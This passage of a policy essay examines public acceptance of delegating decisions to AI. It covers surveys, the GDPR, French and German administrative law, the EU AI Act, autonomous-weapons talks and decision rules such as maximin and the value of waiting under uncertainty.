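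These stated limits are stricter than the risks people already live with. Half the Korean participants would accept a death rate from human driving of about 1 in 100,000 a year, but the actual rate was 8.5 in 100,000. In China the actual rate was about 90 times what half the participants would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that people have to put up with more risk than they would like to get the benefits of cars. A regulator should therefore treat such figures as evidence of what people want, and be cautious about using them to predict what people will tolerate.

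Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND analysis which estimated that allowing self-driving cars as soon as they were 10% safer than average, rather than waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that these cars would still crash often, and that an angry public might then reject them and lose the benefit. The estimate could still be right, but only if people keep using the cars after the first deaths.

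### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

A better safety record may not be enough to persuade people to let a machine make a decision with an obvious moral element. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray ran nine studies, including several on decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked leaving these decisions to machines, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They disliked it even when the machine's decision turned out well.

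This moral aversion differs from the usual reluctance to rely on software. *Robo-investment aversion* points out that people typically turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, whereas moral aversion can arise without one. In experiments that *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews, people also hesitated to delegate decisions that would also affect a third party. Benefits decisions always affect someone other than the official who delegates them, so people who happily use AI for their own errands may still object to officials using it for these decisions.

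The aversion varies with the situation. In a small, 43-person experiment, *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021) found that people's willingness to hand over a task depended on the level of risk and on the setting (a city, a hospital or a warehouse). *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people avoided an algorithm more often as the consequences of a decision became more serious. The paper calls this a tragedy because avoiding the algorithm reduced the chance of success in the decisions that mattered most. That is fair when people know the algorithm is better, but when its reliability is in doubt, it is reasonable to want more proof before a graver decision, as most safety regulators do.

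Bigman and Gray tested whether people would find machines more acceptable in a purely advisory role. Using machines only as advisers stops short of delegating decisions to them, and people can resist even their advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett studied 2,604 people and found that they expected artificial advisers to be more likely than humans to judge actions only by their total consequences, and distrusted advisers who reasoned this way.

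### Which decisions people would hand over

Recent surveys show large differences in people's willingness to let AI handle decisions that look alike to an engineer. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78% would let AI translate for a patient, including 26% who would let it do so without human review. Only 5% would let AI decide health insurance claims by itself, and 46% want it to have no part in them.

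Among upper-income Americans, 86% were open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. The two groups probably agree about what a harmful refill is. Poorer patients may be less confident that someone will notice a mistake, or may find it harder to see a doctor if something goes wrong. If so, the gap is more about trust and exposure to harm than about values, and easy access to a pharmacist might do more to close it than a public debate.

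People often prefer a combination of human and machine. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants gave an average trust score of 3.41 to human workers, 3.43 to teams of humans and AI, and only 3.02 to AI agents alone. These participants came from online panels and researchers' own contacts, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so the general public might be more wary.

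Attitudes can also change quickly. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Both surveys covered the same seven decisions, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. The share of answers that called an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share that wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Most still favoured some combination of humans and AI. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. In medical decisions, the gaps between women and men, and between French and German speakers, widened.

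The wording of a survey limits how far a regulator can rely on it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) lists letting AI set criminal sentences "without human review" as one use. It also lists using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits, but doesn't mention review there. Someone who approves of using AI for benefits might be picturing an official who checks each case. An agency that wants to know whether people would accept full delegation has to say in the question that nobody will check the AI's decisions.

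### Whether cohesion raises tolerance

None of this evidence shows that cohesion makes people more tolerant of delegated risk. The Moral Machine compared moral preferences across countries but did not measure how much risk people would accept. The surveys in China and South Korea measured acceptable risk but not cohesion, and two countries would be too few to separate the effect of cohesion from those of income, road conditions or experience with technology.

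Some results suggest that other influences are stronger. Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi had the safety record of an average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk if the taxi drove itself, and lower trust in the vehicle explained the difference. Trust in a machine is different from trust in institutions or fellow citizens. In Switzerland, acceptance fell within 17 months, although a society's cohesion usually changes slowly. News coverage of AI grew sharply over the same years and may have contributed to the fall, but the Swiss study cannot establish a cause.

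The Pew results also show that people can agree in rejecting a use of AI. Americans come close to consensus that AI should not decide insurance claims without review, and a more cohesive country might reject the idea even more firmly.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need to measure shared values and trust separately in many regions, then ask people there about the same delegated risk, such as a benefits system with a known rate of wrongful refusals. They would also need to control for income and experience with AI. An accident would provide a better test. If the cohesion argument is right, then after a fatal crash, support for driverless taxis should fall less in cohesive cities than in divided ones with a similar safety record. Until someone finds such a pattern, a regulator should not cite national unity as a reason to permit a riskier system.

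### Majorities, experience and trade-offs

Even if cohesion did raise tolerance, those who tolerate the risk might not be the people exposed to it. Suppose 80% of a country approves of an automated benefits system. Approval could be 88% among a majority that makes up nine-tenths of the population and 8% among a minority that suffers most of the errors. The Dutch benefits scandal showed how badly a scoring system can treat minorities. A close-knit majority may find such a system easier to accept because its members rarely meet the people it harms.

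Agreement on values does not by itself protect minorities, because people can agree on unequal treatment, as the Moral Machine's results on social status suggest. A defender of the cohesion argument can answer that a society which abandons its minorities is not truly cohesive, or that equal treatment is among its shared values, but both answers depend on which values people share. A regulator should therefore report the views of the groups most exposed to error separately, and not let a high national average outweigh them.

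Preferences also change with experience. The Moral Machine recorded opinions before self-driving cars had faced such choices in public, and Awad and colleagues warn that attitudes may change once there are real, named victims. A steady average can also hide shifts within groups. Americans' overall expectations of AI in healthcare hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, but the share of adults under 30 who expected it to worsen patients' health rose from 29% to 45%, while people aged 65 and over became more hopeful.

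Opinions change, which is a reason to repeat a survey, though an early one is still useful as a baseline. A regulator should not treat consent from 2022 as consent to whatever a system does in 2026, particularly if an update has given it new powers. It also should not base its decision only on opinions from one week of alarming news. Repeating the same questions at fixed intervals would help to distinguish a lasting change from a brief reaction.

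People can also agree on an aim but disagree about what to give up for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This is unusually broad agreement, but it doesn't measure how strict they want the standards to be or how much delay they would accept.

People who agree that benefits decisions should be accurate can still disagree about which mistakes are worse. Suppose an agency can run its system on either of two settings. For every 1,000 claims, the strict setting wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly pays 5, while the lenient setting wrongly refuses 5 and wrongly pays 30. Both make 35 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment would score the harm at 65 for the strict setting and 40 for the lenient one. Someone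 with the opposite view would reverse the scores. The two discover that they disagree only when the agency has to choose a setting.

Experts can leave such choices open too. Germany's ethics commission prohibited distinctions by age but took no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Agreement on aims still helps, because it rules out some options and gives people a common starting point. Before approving a system, a regulator can find out how far people agree by asking them about actual trade-offs, with numbers.

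### What a regulator can do with disagreement

When people still disagree after seeing the numbers, the regulator needs a fair way to proceed. Braun recommends involving the public early, while it is still possible to decide against delegation. One method is a deliberative panel, in which a few dozen people chosen by lot hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. A panel could compare the strict and lenient benefits settings and say how many wrongful payments its members would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. Its reasons may be as useful as its answer, because they can reveal options the agency had missed, such as paying doubtful claims provisionally while an official checks them.

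Panels take months, and the organisers have to pay for staff, venues and members' time. The organisers also influence the result by choosing the experts and the question. Random selection can leave out small groups. A panel of 50 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 4% of the population, so organisers may need to reserve places. After several weekends of study, the panel may also reach a view that the rest of the public, which has not heard the evidence, does not share.

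The regulator can instead refer the dispute to the legislature, which has the authority to choose between competing values. This makes sense when the choice affects everyone and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. Braun notes a common criticism in political science that legislatures weaken electoral accountability by handing hard questions to officials. Referral returns the question to elected politicians, but it can be slow. Britain's self-driving safety principles, for example, were expected to take three years. Legislators may also return a phrase such as "careful and competent" and leave the regulator to work out what it means. A narrow question with two or three costed options is harder to answer vaguely. Because the majority wins a vote, referral does not by itself protect a minority that bears most of the errors.

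Letting rules vary by region can reduce the number of people who live under a rule they reject. Suppose a country is evenly divided over driverless taxis, but one region supports them by 80% to 20% and another region of equal size opposes them by the same margin. Any national rule would go against the views of half the population, whereas regional rules would go against the views of only a fifth. If each region were evenly divided, regional rules would also go against the views of half the population. Regional differences in rules can also serve as an experiment.

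Letting each region set its own rules adds complexity and leads to unequal treatment. A taxi company has to adapt its service to each region, and a passenger may have to change cars at the boundary. These are nuisances, but two benefit claimants with identical circumstances could reasonably object if where they lived determined which of them received benefits. Local rules also work badly when harm crosses borders. For example, a fraud filter that one region permits may block a payment to a shop in another.

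Individual choice does the most to let people live by their own values. A passenger can book a human driver, and a patient can ask a doctor to renew a prescription. But the choice protects only the person who makes it, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing the street with driverless taxis. With card payments, the people most eager to avoid automatic checks would include fraudsters, so a bank would have to find another way to verify anyone who opted out.

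Keeping a human alternative also costs money. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and one official can decide 1,000 of them. If 5% of claimants choose a human, the agency needs five officials. If 46% do, the same as the share of Americans who wanted no AI in insurance decisions, it needs 46 officials and loses almost half the staff savings it expected. An agency might be tempted to discourage people from choosing a human by making that route slow. A claimant who has no money for food cannot wait twelve weeks for an official when the machine could decide the claim today, so an opt-out is a real choice only if officials decide claims within a reasonable time.

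None of these methods gives civilians who live near a military target much say. They usually cannot sit on the attacking country's panels, vote for its legislature or opt out of the attack, so that country cannot substitute its own citizens' agreement for theirs.

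## Decisions the law keeps for humans

A legislature can also require a human to make a decision, however well a machine performs. Lawmakers may do this because they think nobody can predict the machine well enough, or because they think a machine should not make the decision even if it were never wrong.

The reason for keeping a decision for humans determines what could change the rule. Suppose a health service keeps prescription renewals for doctors because it cannot tell which patients the software will get wrong. A reliable way of flagging those patients would remove the objection. But if a country requires a human judge because a prisoner is owed a sentence from someone who can answer for it, more accurate software would not remove the objection. When lawmakers don't state their reason, engineers tend to offer test results to people whose objection isn't about accuracy.

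### What better performance could solve

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman separates three problems with autonomous systems: practicality, morality and legitimacy.

Managing the risks of a new technology such as driverless cars is a practical problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving. This problem calls for better performance. Engineers can correct such faults, and legislators can decide who pays for them.

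The moral question is whether a machine should make certain decisions at all. Chesterman's example is the deliberate killing of people in war. Someone who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill would still object if it made fewer mistakes.

The problem of legitimacy arises with public authorities, whose decisions people accept partly because of how officials reach them. A private company may hire a man because his name is Jared, as Chesterman points out, but his name should not affect whether he receives benefits. Clear reasons and a proper appeal can make decisions considerably more legitimate, while greater accuracy does little, so an agency may be able to solve this problem without reducing the software's error rate.

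Chesterman illustrates each problem with one technology, but most delegated decisions raise more than one problem. A targeting system also has to recognise a tank correctly, and a benefits system has to add up a claimant's income. A regulator should therefore consider all three problems for every decision and note which ones a successful test would not resolve.

### Article 22 and automated decisions about people

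A 1978 French law prohibited public bodies and companies from basing decisions solely on automatic processing that described someone's profile or personality. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and expanded it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

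Chesterman reports two early arguments for the European rule: people should be able to influence important decisions about themselves, and officials should not abdicate their responsibilities when a computer has approved an outcome. Both arguments are about legitimacy, and Article 22 would apply even to a credit-scoring program that never made a mistake.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In December 2023 it ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a woman before a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed her a useful explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also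 treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

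Together, the rulings make it harder to avoid the article by adding a person who merely passes on the machine's answer. National courts still have to decide how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the prohibition applies.

The exceptions mean that Article 22 reserves fewer decisions for humans than it seems to. A government that wants to automate benefits decisions can pass a law authorising it. The article gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is based on a contract or consent, but leaves the safeguards for other decisions largely to the authorising law. A borrower may therefore have a firmer right to speak to a person than a benefits claimant has. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed the rule further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and obtain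 human intervention, but keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data.

### French and German limits on automated government

The French parliament widened the use of algorithms in government in 2018. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld the law as constitutional because of its safeguards. An agency must tell people when an algorithm made a decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If someone asks the agency to reconsider, its answer must not rest on the algorithm alone. An agency may not fully automate a decision that uses sensitive data, such as health records.

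The Council also held that the agency must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible terms, how it handled their case. An agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This restriction serves both legitimacy and predictability. The agency owes the claimant an explanation, and it cannot give one if the rules changed overnight without its knowledge. An algorithm that learned from past cases and then stayed fixed could satisfy the condition about self-revision, provided officials approved each new version. But the agency would still have to explain its decisions, which it probably cannot do at present if it relies on a large language model. A reliable method for tracing the model's reasoning might solve this problem, but reducing the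 model's errors would not.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means the law lets the official choose what to do, such as whether to order the removal of an illegal building. A margin of judgement means the law leaves the official to assess whether an open-ended condition is met, as an examiner does when marking an essay.

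The case for such a line predates computers. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation and Policy*, recount a long debate among legal theorists over whether officials can apply law mechanically. H. L. A. Hart, for example, argued that lawmakers write rules with typical cases in mind, so an official who meets an unforeseen case has to choose between competing interests. Tax and social security law leave officials less room for such choices because legislators often write them as detailed rules and calculations to minimise discretion.

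A strict benefits rule may appear to exclude a claimant who is plainly in need, and Micklitz and colleagues warn that removing all discretion could defeat the purpose of the scheme. German social law lets an agency automate a benefits decision when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it, but requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

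The German rule mainly protects legitimacy, because it applies no matter how well a machine imitates an official's judgement. It also limits automation to decisions that usually have a checkable answer, which makes testing easier. But it does not guarantee that the software is right, so an agency that passes the discretion test still needs evidence of reliability. Australia's "Robo-debt" programme of 2015 systematically applied rules to recover welfare overpayments, but the rules were incomplete versions of complicated legal provisions. Chesterman reports that around one in five people wrongly received debt notices.

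Sometimes a decision belongs to a human only because of how a statute is worded. A British taxpayer penalised for filing late objected that a computer had produced his notice, although the law referred to "an officer of the Board". In 2018 a tribunal agreed that the wording required "a real 'flesh and blood' officer". Two years later Parliament changed the law to let the tax authority use a computer. Nobody had made a moral case for keeping that decision human, so there was little reason to keep the requirement once it became inconvenient.

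### The AI Act's bans and the turn to constitutional values

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices, most of which would be objectionable even if the software worked perfectly. The bans have applied since February 2025.

| Banned practice | Main objection | Would greater accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm | It undermines free choice | No, it could make the harm worse |
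| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to harmful effect | It takes advantage of weakness | No, for the same reason |
| Scoring people's social behaviour and penalising them unfairly or in unrelated settings | It is unfair and may exclude them | No |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | People should answer for what they have done | No |
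| Collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | It enables mass surveillance | No |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The science is weak, and employers and schools hold power over those they monitor | Partly |
| Using bodily data to infer such things as race, religion or political opinions | It invades privacy and invites discrimination | No |
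| Identifying people live in public places for policing, with exceptions | It enables surveillance, and errors may fall unequally | Partly |

Few of these bans reserve a decision for a human, because the EU wants nobody to use AI for the banned practices. The ban on crime prediction comes closest, since software may still support a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. Where the Act permits live facial recognition, police normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

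The ban on inferring emotions at work rests on both kinds of objection. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science and the limited reliability of such systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers. A company that built an accurate emotion detector could fairly ask lawmakers to drop the scientific objection, but its product would give employers even more power over staff.

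Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, see these laws as part of a wider change. European rules on food, health and the environment traditionally relied on scientific evidence of harm, with precaution where the evidence was incomplete. EU digital law instead judges risk by its effect on constitutional values, especially fundamental rights and democracy. Vargas and De Gregorio attribute this change to two things: harms such as lost privacy or algorithmic bias are hard to measure by the methods used for a toxic chemical, and a few private companies hold much of the data and power.

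The change gives a regulator grounds to refuse a system that passes every technical test. It also creates a difficulty that Vargas and De Gregorio recognise, because the law often leaves companies to assess the risks their own products pose to rights. Unlike a chemical firm's toxicity test, which another laboratory can repeat, a company's conclusion that its intrusion on privacy is proportionate is a judgement that another assessor may dispute.

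Rights can also conflict. A benefits system that searches bank records may invade claimants' privacy but get money to them sooner, and a regulator who appeals to constitutional values still has to decide which matters more. Measurements can help with that decision. A search that shortens the wait by one day is hard to justify, but many claimants might welcome one that shortens it by two months.

### Weapons that choose their targets

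Autonomous weapons raise both objections, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats them separately. In May 2021, according to its *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit certain types and strictly regulate all others. It would ban unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because they are indiscriminate. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, largely on ethical grounds. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but if it targeted people it would still be prohibited under the second.

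The word "sufficiently" will be hard to define. The ICRC (2026) explains in a position paper that an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings match a general profile of a target, so its user is always partly uncertain about what it will hit. If that uncertainty alone made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon, including the missile defences that navies have used on ships since the 1970s. The ICRC would regulate some autonomous weapons rather than ban them, so a treaty would have to state how much uncertainty is too much.

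The ICRC (2019) observed that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for predictability, human supervision and the ability to switch the machine off. It would be odd to set lower standards for weapons. But unlike factory robots, weapons face opponents who try to deceive them, so a weapon that met the same standard in trials could still be less predictable in battle.

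*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes how a system that nobody can inspect becomes more dangerous when it also acts. Suppose image-recognition software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human who reviews the footage can see the mistake and decide not to attack. If the software controls a weapon, it may attack the person, perhaps beyond radio range, where nobody can stop it. Users who don't know what mistakes the software makes also cannot set limits to prevent them.

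Wood and Rebera nevertheless think that armies can use such systems responsibly if the people deploying them have good character and well-trained judgement, and know enough about how the systems work. They argue that experienced people notice morally important features of a situation that no rulebook lists. For example, a person may see a reason not to shoot a soldier who is a lawful target. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it is weaker for a weapon that picks its target after launch, because the commander decides only whether to launch. Failures are also rare, so commanders have little experience of them to learn from.

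Supporters reply that these weapons should be compared with human soldiers, who make terrible mistakes. Many war crimes result from fatigue, fear or anger, and Chesterman cites researchers who expect machines without these weaknesses to follow the laws of war more faithfully. He thinks some common technical objections can be overcome, including the claim that a machine could never recognise a soldier who is surrendering. However, armies lack the record of realistic tests that would confirm the researchers' forecast.

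A lower error rate might not save lives either. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5 of every 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 2. If the army carries out 2,500 attacks instead of 1,000 because the weapon is cheap and puts fewer of its soldiers at risk, there will still be five wrongful attacks. Any more attacks than that would leave civilians worse off.

Chesterman (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons may eventually comply with the law better than humans. On this account, the case for prohibiting them is that morality requires a human to take responsibility for such choices. A defender of the weapons could answer that the commander who launches one takes responsibility. Two Chinese scholars whom Chesterman cites have proposed holding the commander or official who decides to use a fully autonomous weapon personally responsible for its serious violations of the laws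 of war.

That proposal works only if the weapon is fairly predictable, because it is unjust to punish commanders for attacks they could not have foreseen. So part of the moral objection depends on the practical one and would weaken as the weapons became more predictable. The remaining part is the belief that no one should die by deliberate force unless a person has chosen that death. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed a similar view in 2018 when he called handing such decisions to machines "morally repugnant". Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will not share this belief, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

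American policy does not reserve for humans the decision to attack a person. A 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive addresses unpredictability through testing and review, and the word "appropriate" lets the military decide how much human judgment each weapon needs. Under such a policy, a sufficiently reliable weapon could select and attack people without anyone approving the target.

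On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States will not decide whether the rules are binding until the drafting ends.

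The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Three days later the president of the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

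Earlier efforts to regulate outsourced violence suggest that voluntary rules can have some value. A 1989 treaty against mercenaries defined them partly by their desire for private gain, which is difficult to prove, and few states joined. The Montreux Document of 2008 set out the duties that states keep when they hire private military companies, rather than trying to outlaw the companies, and identified some activities that states may not outsource. Chesterman thinks this is a better model for machines because it focuses on the government's responsibility and avoids disputes over how to define the agent. This model depends on governments wanting to comply, and Chesterman observes that opposition to autonomous weapons has been strongest among the states least able to build them.

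### Whether to use the machine at all

The weapons talks at least began with the question of whether machines should make the decision, which much regulation of civilian AI does not address. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski argues that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms, and then tries to fix the technology so that they can use it. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

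Suppose a benefits agency finds that its system wrongly refuses disabled claimants twice as often as others. Risk regulation would have the agency retrain the system, audit the results and monitor the error rate. Each step makes sense, but none requires the agency to consider whether software should be refusing people their only income.

Kaminski adds that risk regulation works best on harms that people can count. A wrongful refusal has a cost in pounds, but the humiliation of arguing with a machine has no obvious unit, so an assessment may omit it. Injuries to marginalised people are especially likely to be missed. Technical language can also disguise policy choices. When an agency sets its system's tolerance for wrongful refusals at 3%, it has decided how much harm to people it will accept for the sake of speed, though it may record the number as an engineering setting.

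The criticism is strongest against the lighter forms of risk regulation, in which a company assesses its own product and records how it has reduced the dangers. It applies less to the AI Act's outright bans on some uses. Some other forms of risk regulation also don't take adoption for granted. Kaminski identifies at least four models, one of which treats risk assessment as a means of democratic oversight, as in America's National Environmental Policy Act. That law requires agencies to compare a project with alternatives, including not going ahead. Before buying any software, a benefits agency could similarly publish an assessment of what would happen if it hired more officials or simplified the rules instead.

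### The cost of keeping a human

Reserving decisions for humans can also harm people. Human officials may be careless, inconsistent or corrupt, and Chesterman acknowledges that this sometimes makes automation preferable. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 benefits claims and a well-tested system would wrongly refuse 20. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, keeping the decision with officials would cause 3,000 extra wrongful refusals annually.

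Chesterman argues that accountable office-holders should perform inherently governmental functions even if a machine would decide better. This is persuasive for judges and ministers, because people need to be able to question, overrule or remove those who govern them. It is less persuasive for routine housing benefit calculations, where most claimants probably care more about getting the right amount on time. Accountability also has to exist in practice, because a claimant gains little from an official whom she cannot identify or contact and who never has to explain the decision.

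An agency can avoid some of this burden by reserving only part of the decision for humans. It could let software approve claims but require an official to make any refusal. Canada's immigration department has used a similar arrangement for some visitor visas: software could find an applicant eligible, but only an officer could refuse one. This gives a human decision to the people who most need one, and everyone else avoids the wait for an official. The agency has to watch for wrongful approvals, and officials may come to assume that any case the software passes to them deserves refusal.

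Legislators can also limit the drawbacks of reserving a decision for humans by stating why they did so. If they let only doctors renew prescriptions because the software's failures are unpredictable, the law should specify what evidence would satisfy them and when they will review the restriction. Otherwise patients may still be waiting for appointments years after the reason for the restriction has gone. A ban on machines choosing whom to kill needs a different kind of review if it rests on principle. Lawmakers may reconsider it when the public's moral views change, but better test results from a manufacturer should not be enough to overturn it.

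## Choosing whether to permit the delegation when the odds are unknown

When the law does not reserve a decision for humans, a regulator has to choose whether a machine may make it. Two regulators who agree on every fact can choose differently because they use different rules for handling unknown odds.

Suppose a health service is considering software that would renew prescriptions across the country. If the software is safe, it will produce a benefit of 100, mostly from quicker treatment and savings in doctors' time. If it has a hidden flaw, it will cause permanent injuries, a harm of 400. The regulator can permit it now, refuse it for good, or wait a year for a study that will reveal whether it is flawed. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10, because patients go without the service in the meantime.

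| Choice | If the software is safe | If it is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 100 | −400 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 90 | 0 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |

The units could be money or years of healthy life. Putting both columns in the same unit requires a value judgement, since someone has to decide how many hours of doctors' time equal one injury.

### Five rules for choosing

The most familiar rule compares expected costs and benefits. The regulator multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If u(a, s) is the value of choice a in situation s, and p(s) is the probability of that situation, the rule is

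choose the a with the highest Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

In 2020, draft guidance from the White House budget office distinguished acceptable risks from harm whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits. In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) objects that the draft never explained what "risk" means, and that AI's greatest risks involve ideas such as fairness, which are hard to quantify. Comparing expected costs with expected benefits also requires probabilities, and an official who has none may be tempted to invent them.

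Maximin needs no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst outcome of each choice and picks the choice whose worst outcome is best:

choose the a with the highest min over s of u(a, s)

Permitting the software could lead to a loss of 400, while the worst result of either waiting or refusing is 0. Waiting and refusing therefore tie under maximin, and waiting is the sensible choice because it gains 90 if the software is safe. But if the study cost 1 whatever it found, the worst result of waiting would be −1. A regulator who followed maximin strictly would then refuse for good, giving up a possible gain of 89 to avoid losing 1.

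Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same situation:

regret(a, s) = (highest u in s) − u(a, s)

The regulator picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. That maximum is 400 for permitting, 100 for refusing and 10 for waiting, so the regulator waits.

The weakness of this rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer also proposes letting the software prescribe new drugs without a doctor, which would produce a gain of 500 if the software is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is flawed. The maximum regret is then 1,000 for the new proposal, 500 for refusing, 410 for waiting and 400 for permitting the original software. The rule now selects permission, although nothing about the original software has changed. A regulator who uses minimax regret should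 therefore control which options go on the list.

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Scientists and campaigners issued a stronger one in 1998, the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Neither version has an agreed formula, but the difference is easy to write down. Let U be the highest chance of serious harm that the evidence leaves open, and t the highest chance the regulator will tolerate.

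weak: if U > t, the regulator may restrict the system

strong: if U > t, the regulator must restrict the system

The weak version removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not determine which restriction to choose. The strong version depends heavily on t. If t is zero, no system can pass, because no finite amount of testing reduces U to zero.

### The value of waiting

Now suppose the regulator believes the prescription software has an 85% chance of being safe. Permitting it now is worth

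0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25

Refusing is worth nothing, so a regulator who considered only those two choices would permit the software. But waiting a year to learn which kind of software it is, and permitting it only if it is safe, is worth

0.85 × 90 = 76.5

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this advantage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. If a choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, a planner who looks only at average outcomes will make the irreversible choice too often. Keeping the option open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

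In the example that value is 60. If the regulator waited a year and learned nothing, it would do best to permit the software then, which is worth 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 = 16.5. Learning the answer raises this to 76.5, because the regulator avoids a 15% chance of losing 400.

Much of the advantage disappears if the harm can be largely undone. Suppose a bank's payment-blocking agent has the same odds and the same benefit, but a flaw would cost only 40 because the bank can unblock cards and compensate customers. Permitting it now is worth

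0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 40 = 79

This is better than waiting, which is still worth 76.5. But a regulator using minimax regret would wait, because the maximum regret is 40 for permitting and 10 for waiting. The rule does not account for the regulator's belief that the agent is probably safe, so it is a poor choice when good evidence supports that belief.

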